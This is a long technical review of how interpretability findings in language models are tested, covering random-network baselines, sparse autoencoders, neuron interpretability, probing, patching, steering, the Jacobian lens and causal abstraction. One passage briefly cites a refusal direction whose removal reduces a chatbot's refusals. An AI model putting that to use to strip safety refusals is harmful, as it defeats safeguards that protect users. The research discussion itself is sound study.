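In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. The analysis found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, and in a thousand tests where no effect exists, about fifty will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

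Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. They acknowledge that a standard correction should remove the correlations, and worry more about effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give.

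Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found such effects for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model, on the model before training, and on two versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar magnitude. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time the word appeared. They then sampled 100 features per autoencoder and had a 70-billion-weight Llama model write the descriptions and score them by fuzzing.

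For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random networks had overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models. The two networks were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly whichever activations it gets.

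The features themselves show what happened. In a late layer of one random network, a feature responded to the word "tasks" wherever it appeared. Another responded to "small". Features of this kind are easy to describe, and a random network has them because it still receives the same vector every time it reads the same word. Multiplying by random weights does not destroy that pattern. If $h = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse and $\varepsilon$ is noise, then

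$$Wh = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

so the same few features describe the output of the random layer, only with new directions. This fits the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, under which even an untrained transformer keeps all the information in its input.

The analogy with the salmon is therefore imperfect. A dead fish recognises no emotions, whereas the random network does carry a signal for "tasks", which the autoencoder correctly detects. It would be wrong, though, to attribute that feature to training or to treat it as part of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues make a similar point, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions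 well. In random networks the features stayed tied to one or a few words, a difference that the average description score doesn't show.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On Gemma-2-2B, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a softer version, the feature directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This version almost matched full training on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and descriptions (0.87 against 0.90). It also matched full training (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal test, in which researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan while its answer for the language stays French.

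Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot establish that features are meaningful. "Random" is too strong a word for the soft version, though, because its features still have a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on explained variance (0.58 and 0.60) and somewhat worse on the causal test (roughly 0.6). A fully random dictionary kept up only when a probe used the single best feature for a concept, with 0.70 for both. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

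Méloux and colleagues want researchers to run such comparisons routinely, and suggest several null models besides full randomisation. For example, randomising a single block of layers tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and comparing against a half-trained checkpoint tests when the finding appeared. In their own trials with probes, testing against random networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. But they call this a low bar. An autoencoder can beat every random baseline and still be one of many dictionaries that fit equally well. To address that problem, they recommend limiting in advance which explanations are allowed.

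### Whether the features help with a task

Another way to test autoencoder features is to build probes on them. If the features are close to the concepts a network uses, the probes should carry over well to new tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied such probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that the features generalise poorly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on downstream tasks in the same year. Korznikov and colleagues list these results among the cases where autoencoders underperform in applications.

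These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool than against the correctness of their features. A linear probe trained on the same labels the test uses may succeed by mixing the target with a correlate, as Klein's probes did, and so could outperform a correct feature. Still, a correct feature should work on unfamiliar data, where relying on correlates does the most harm, so poor generalisation is some evidence against the features.

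### Fit as a way of finding candidates

Defenders can accept most of this and give reconstruction a smaller role. They can use a good fit only to choose which features to examine, then intervene on the original network to test whether those features matter. Korznikov and colleagues leave room for this view, since they present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment on autoencoders.

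Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, work this way. Researchers first train a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of part of a network from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it does this through a few active features. The researchers then run a single prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the next word. They draw the result as a graph.

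At this stage the graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the transcoder's imitation of the network. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. A successful test is valid no matter how they found the features, even if they guessed them.

This division of labour has two weaknesses. First, interventions can reject a bad candidate but cannot supply one that the dictionary left out, and in the synthetic experiment most dictionaries left out nearly all the rarer features. Second, successful interventions need to be compared with a baseline. The frozen decoder scored roughly 0.6 on the Paris test even though its directions had not been fitted to anything, so a successful edit is weak evidence for a particular feature when the experimenter could choose among thousands.

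### Going back to the network's own neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers need a fitted dictionary. Their argument concerns the neurons in a transformer's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position of the text at a time. Each neuron has an activation that multiplies one fixed vector. The MLP adds the resulting vectors to the residual stream, the list of activations that all layers read from and add to.

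The remixing problem does not arise for neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each neuron separately, and for most matrices $\sigma(Mu) \neq M\sigma(u)$, so remixing the neurons would change what the network computes. The network's design therefore fixes the units, and nobody has to choose a $\lambda$ or a dictionary size. Researchers had given up on neurons in 2023 over a separate question, whether a person can describe what each one does.

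Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped make the original case against neurons. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

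For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A comparable project in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Part of the difference comes from a broader definition of one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", and treats this as one concept that grew offshoots. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many of the weaker activations one examines.

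*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, gives firmer evidence from one model. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was again with random text.

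Tigges and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, which scores a description by its effect on the network. They switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then substituted the activations that a judge had predicted from the description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. A description that was right only where the neuron's activity didn't affect the model's predictions would fail this test, even if it predicted firing well.

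Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the text concerns either a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. This neuron's inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but its effect is simple. Standard description scoring would have missed this because it is based only on what makes a feature active.

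Neurons can also replace transcoders in tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

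Critics of Cammarata's essay disagree mostly about how much follows from it. Newsroom America (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since one can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

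The most detailed objection concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other model families without mixture-of-experts layers. A complete account of one prediction therefore involves more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

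The same post suggests that expert neurons may look cleaner than they are. Each expert receives only the tokens the model routes to it, so its neurons have less variety to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The author has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, and notes that its routing depends much less on the token, so the result may not carry over.

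Dictionaries would still be useful even if MLP neurons were clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLPs, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, researchers can study the MLPs without a dictionary but will still need one, or something like it, for the residual stream.

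## Causal use: removing, replacing and adding information

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe or a sparse autoencoder picks up, researchers change that information and observe the output. The network uses a representation if changing it alters the output in the way the representation's content implies. Errors after damage are weak evidence of use, because damaging almost any part of BERT will make it choose some wrong verbs. If a direction represents the subject's number, setting it to "plural" should make BERT choose "are" after "The key next to the counter" and leave the rest of its English intact.

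### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes part of the computation by setting a neuron, a component's output or the value along a direction to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Concept erasure is more selective, since it removes only the directions from which a probe can predict a chosen property. Hao and Linzen's formula does this for grammatical number when $\alpha = 1$. A researcher applies it at one layer, lets the later layers run, and measures how often the model chooses the correct verb. If accuracy falls to about 50%, the choice of verb depended on something in the erased direction. The direction may have held other information besides number, and the result doesn't show how later layers use number to choose the verb.

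Activation patching replaces a value instead of deleting it. The researcher runs "The keys next to the counter" and stores the activations at "keys" in, say, layer 8. The researcher then runs "The key next to the counter", overwrites the activations at "key" with the stored ones, and lets the run finish. Let $D = \log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$. A common score is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{singular}}}{D_{\text{plural}} - D_{\text{singular}}}$$

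If $D$ is −4 for the singular sentence, 4 for the plural one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. A patch tests for a particular change of verb, which merely damaging the representation would rarely produce. But it copies everything that differs between the two runs, so the sentences should differ only in number. Causal abstraction builds on the same operation, where it is called an interchange intervention. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also altered the encoded information, and criticised earlier methods for only removing it or for using gradients in ways that are harder to control.

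Steering adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. For grammatical number, $v$ might be the average activation in plural sentences minus the average in singular ones. If the model writes "are" more often as $\alpha$ grows, $v$ can control the verb. But without steering, the verb may depend on a different mechanism.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared what a probe can decode from a model with how removing that information affects the model's predictions. They studied BERT's final activations, from which it predicts words. For each of six grammatical and semantic properties, they erased directions by the same repeated probing that Hao and Linzen later used, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

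The experiment had two controls. One erased the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any erasure of that size would do. The other gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could explain the drop in accuracy.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions erased (of 768) | BERT after erasure | BERT after random erasure |
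|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

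BERT most clearly uses part of speech. Erasing the 12 coarse tags lowered its accuracy by 32 points, from about 94%, while random erasure lowered it by fewer than five. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. A probe could identify them easily, yet erasing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers.

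Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size, $p = 0.871$). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties only a correlation near 0.9 would have been statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to rank the properties, since always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on named entities. Ranking them by how far the probe beats that guess raises the correlation with BERT's loss of accuracy to about 0.77. The phrase boundaries still show that a decodable property need not affect the output, but the experiment doesn't show that probe accuracy is uninformative about whether BERT uses a property.

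The results for grammatical relations show why the random control matters. Erasing these relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points, but it also left only 30 of 768 dimensions, and random erasure on that scale lowered accuracy by 82 points. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words as it does in training, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of erasure. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, that result gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations at this layer.

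### Sufficiency, necessity and backups

Patching tests whether a part of the network is sufficient for a change in output, meaning that altering that part alone brings the change about. Ablation tests whether the part is necessary for an output, meaning that the output would have been different without it. Suppose a network keeps two copies of the subject's number and writes "are" if either copy is plural. When the subject is singular, patching a plural value into either copy produces "are", so each copy is sufficient. When the subject is plural, erasing one copy changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the network instead wrote "are" only when both copies were plural, patching one copy would change nothing and erasing one would turn "are" into "is", so each copy would be necessary but not sufficient.

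Joshi and colleagues object when researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call that set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the set is sufficient, but other sets may be too. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to run the test in both directions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests necessity. Even if a set passes both tests, other sets may pass them too.

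Ablation can also underestimate how much a network normally relies on a part, because later components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads (components that move information between positions) in GPT-2 Small take over when the heads that usually do a job are switched off. McGrath and colleagues named the general pattern the Hydra effect in 2023.

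Suppose the head that normally carries the subject's grammatical number adds 3 to the score of "are" relative to "is". When a researcher switches it off, a backup head that had been adding nothing starts to add 2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5 and the main head looks unimportant. If the researcher holds the backup head's contribution at zero during the ablation, the score falls by 3. Both measurements are correct. The net effect of removing the main head is 0.5, and its direct contribution in an ordinary run is 3.

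The opposite error occurs when an ablation puts the network in a state that it never reaches on real inputs. A neuron whose activation is close to 10 on every sentence carries almost no information about the sentence, but the later layers were trained with its activation near 10. Setting the neuron to zero could therefore ruin the output and make the neuron look essential, whereas setting it to its average would change almost nothing. However, an average can also be a value that no real sentence produces. If the value along a direction for grammatical number is near −2 for singular subjects and near +2 for plural ones, the average is 0. Copying a value from another sentence avoids this, although the copied value may still clash with the rest of the activations. Learned alignment maps can also rely on states that real inputs never produce.

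### Detecting a concept and controlling it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. It used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts for each layer studied and, for most methods, the same 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test measured how well a method separates text that contains the concept from text that doesn't, including text that uses a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered instructions unrelated to the concept while the method pushed it toward the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

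| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in averages detects concepts as well as the probe does and steers more than twice as well. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing features by how well they detect the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1 learns one direction that does fairly well at both detection and steering, so the two abilities don't have to conflict.

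A probe that detects a concept perfectly can still give a poor direction for steering. Let the activations be $h = (c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is an unrelated property, such as the text's formality. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers $c$ exactly, because subtracting the second number cancels $n$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activations raises $c$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so the text also becomes less formal. Adding $(1, 0)$ changes only $c$, and the difference in averages gives this direction when $n$ is independent of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the same distinction for autoencoders. They take a feature's meaning from the decoder, which writes activations, because the encoder's weights may also reflect the cancelling of other signals.

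Jørgensen and Hansen think the benchmark underestimated autoencoders because it relied on automatic descriptions of their features. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, filtered the features by a quick estimate of their effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. The features then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Features chosen without the effect estimate were also "surprisingly causal" of their labels, so careful labelling can partly predict which features will steer the output.

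Other work finds that a feature that detects a concept often fails to steer the model towards it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that reliably detects words like "primary". Steering with it hardly changed the text at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Features chosen for their effect on the output steered better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

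Even two causal tests can give different results for the same layer. Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of patching, to locate facts in a model. They add noise to the name in a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original activations layer by layer and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers. Some editing methods used such results to choose which weights to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit would work there. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back the old answer, but an edit can insert a new answer at a layer that had little to do with the old one.

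### Why a steering direction need not be a variable

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of successful steering in chatbots. Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal greatly reduced a model's refusals and whose addition increased them. This suggests but does not establish that the model has a "refusal variable", which is set when the model processes a request and used when it produces an answer.

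The agreement example shows why this needs more evidence. Adding a vector near the end of a network can raise the score of "are" and lower the score of "is". This will reliably change the verb in any sentence, but the vector carries no information about the subject. A variable for the subject's number should have wider and more specific effects. Setting it to plural should turn "is" into "are" and "has" into "have", and make "they" more likely than "it" in the next sentence. It should not change "walked", because English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" don't show number.

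Joshi and colleagues add that a steering vector may mix several concepts, may be one of many that work equally well, or may rely on a shortcut that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. They ask for evidence that the effect carries over to new kinds of text, stays specific, and combines correctly with the rest of the computation. Showing that it combines correctly requires a hypothesis about what the rest of the computation is.

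### Reading activations by their effects

The standard a researcher chooses also affects methods that only read activations. A transformer turns its final activations into word scores by multiplying them by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. Because earlier layers may encode the same content differently, the tuned lens first passes the activations through a learned map (a matrix plus a constant) for each layer. Researchers train this map to match the model's final output (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026), so the tuned lens applies the predictive standard.

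Anthropic's Jacobian lens instead defines a readout by causal effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked how a tiny change to the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activations at that position and every later one. They averaged the answer over positions and a thousand prompts:

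$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens applies $W_U$ to $J_\ell h_\ell$, after the model's usual rescaling, and lists the words with the highest scores. These are the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

An average effect and a best fit are sometimes the same thing. If $h$ follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then for any smooth function $f$ whose averages exist,

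$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, f(h))$$

The left side is the average effect of a small change, and the right side gives the slopes of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout and to work out where they differ. They differ when activations are not Gaussian. For example, if $h$ is always −1 or +1 and $f(h) = h^3$, the best-fitting slope is 1 but the derivative is 3. In a starker case, the inert gender neuron has a Jacobian of exactly zero because it has no outgoing weights, but a lens trained on predictive fit could still give it weight for predicting "she".

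For a Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt whose answer was "red", the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues then compared these two lenses and the logit lens on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to work out. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most often in all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly in two. On two-step factual prompts, deleting its directions changed the output about twice as much as deleting those of the other lenses. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, and the tuned lens was the best, so ranking them by predictive fit would have put the most causally relevant lens last.

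Some of this follows from the definition, since the method selects directions for their effect on words. In more telling tests, the researchers swapped an intermediate concept and checked whether the answer, a different word, changed to match. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" and answers "8". When the researchers exchanged its values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, random swaps of this kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction might contain some "8". If it did, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier.

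A further test compared a description's causal effect with the share of the representation it accounts for. The researchers averaged activations to find a direction for each hidden concept, then split it into a part built from Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. A description chosen to capture the most variance would therefore have focused on the part that had less effect on the answer. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, the success rate for swapping it fell to 6%.

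Whether a model uses a representation can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the language's name about equally often whatever the task. Swapping the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the language or an author who wrote in it. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model must have information about the language to do this, but it gets that information from somewhere other than the representation they swapped. They used only eight passages, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

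Replications have had mixed results. Neel Nanda reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* and found its main claims convincing. With two students, Nanda reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. On two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers of that much smaller model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions corrupt the lens's average with noise, and that a version that mostly discards them recovers intermediate concepts more reliably. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

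### How papers word their causal results

In their audit, Joshi and colleagues estimated how often papers claim more than tests like these support. They placed each claim, and the method behind it, on one of Pearl's three rungs. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used language from a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result reported as showing that a component "encodes" something or belongs to "the circuit". In 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, as when a probing result was used to support a claim about what a model encodes. Overclaiming was no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

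The figure depends heavily on the coding rules. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims, and people checked 43 of them against the papers. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims and agreed only moderately on the rungs (0.56 for the claims' wording, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rules treated "may encode" as if it were "encodes", and took "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the paper later said otherwise. Accepting 12 of the disputed phrases as convention lowers the share to 47%. The sample was also not drawn at random from the field. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

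## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

Patching or steering a single direction tests a claim about one part of a network. Many descriptions cover several variables and how the network combines them to reach its output. Such a description is a small algorithm, and causal abstraction is the theory of when a large system implements one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since they can read all its weights. But they lack a simpler account that people can follow and that is still true of the network.

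### When a coarse variable fails

The theory began outside interpretability, with the question of when a few summary quantities can safely replace many detailed ones. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once thought was an important cause of heart disease. In trials, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Some trials found that a higher total led to more heart disease, and others that it led to less.

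The trials disagreed because total cholesterol includes two kinds with opposite effects. LDL promotes heart disease, while HDL protects against it by helping to clear LDL out of the arteries, as *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these are the only two kinds and a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL. A diet that gives the patient an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 results in a risk of 100, while one that gives 130 and 70 results in a risk of 60. Both diets set the total to 200, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to 200 is undefined unless we also specify how much of it is LDL and how much is HDL.

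Total cholesterol could still predict heart disease well in a population where people differ mostly in LDL, because those with a higher total would have more heart disease. It would then meet the predictive standard but fail the causal one. Temperature is a more successful summary, because one can work out how heating a litre of gas changes its pressure without following any of its roughly $10^{22}$ molecules.

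### Two routes to the same answer

To state the definition, call the detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ and the simple one $\mathcal{H}$. A function $\tau$ translates states of $\mathcal{L}$ into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$ for the state that the detailed model reaches on input $x$ under intervention $i$. For models without randomness, such as a neural network with fixed weights, Rubenstein and colleagues' condition comes down to

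$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input and every permitted intervention. On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then translates the result. On the right, one translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes always give the same answer.

Total cholesterol fails this condition no matter what equation we write for it. The two diets translate into the same intervention, "set the total to 200", so the right side is the same for both, but the left side gives a risk of 100 for one and 60 for the other. If the only permitted interventions were diets that left HDL at 50, the total would pass. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that an abstraction's validity depends on the interventions it has to cover.

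Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). The condition above lets $\tau$ use all the low-level variables to compute each high-level one, so a variable of the simple model needn't correspond to any particular part of the detailed one. In what they call a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and $\tau$ computes each high-level value from its own group alone. Every intervention on the simple model must also have a counterpart in the detailed one, so nobody can make a bad abstraction pass by leaving out the interventions on which it fails. They call this version the cleanest, though they think weaker ones suit some applications.

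*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied these definitions to interpretability. The detailed model is the network, the simple model is a high-level algorithm that someone thinks the network implements, and the groups are sets of neurons. The alignment map is the function that matches parts of the activations to the variables they stand for.

### A worked example: are two pairs alike?

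In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects and must decide whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists have long used the task to test relational reasoning. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results.

A network that gets every answer right may or may not work this way. A researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher patches values from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

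| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base $(a,a,b,c)$ | True | False | False |
| Source $(d,e,f,f)$ | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's left value | False | False | True |

Replacing the base's left value with the source's changes the algorithm's output for the base from False to True. If some part of the network holds the left equality, copying that part from the source run into the base run must also change the network's output to True. The network outputs False for both inputs without this intervention, so it cannot pass the test by repeating its original output or copying the source's.

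Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{N}_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of base and source pairs, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $X$ is a variable of the algorithm, and $Z$ is the part of the activations that is supposed to represent $X$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

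The same IIA can be excellent or worthless depending on how the researcher chose the pairs, so it has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the left value differs between base and source in half the pairs. Swapping a neuron with no outgoing weights never changes the network's answer, so the network agrees with the algorithm only when the left values are the same, and IIA is 50%. Swapping an entire layer makes the network give the source's answer, which also scores 50% if the right values differ independently in half the pairs. If the left value differed in only a tenth of the pairs, swapping the neuron with no outgoing weights would score 90%.

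### Distributed alignment search

The first studies of this kind looked for each variable in its own set of neurons, and tried many sets by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network why this can miss a variable that is there. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

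$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

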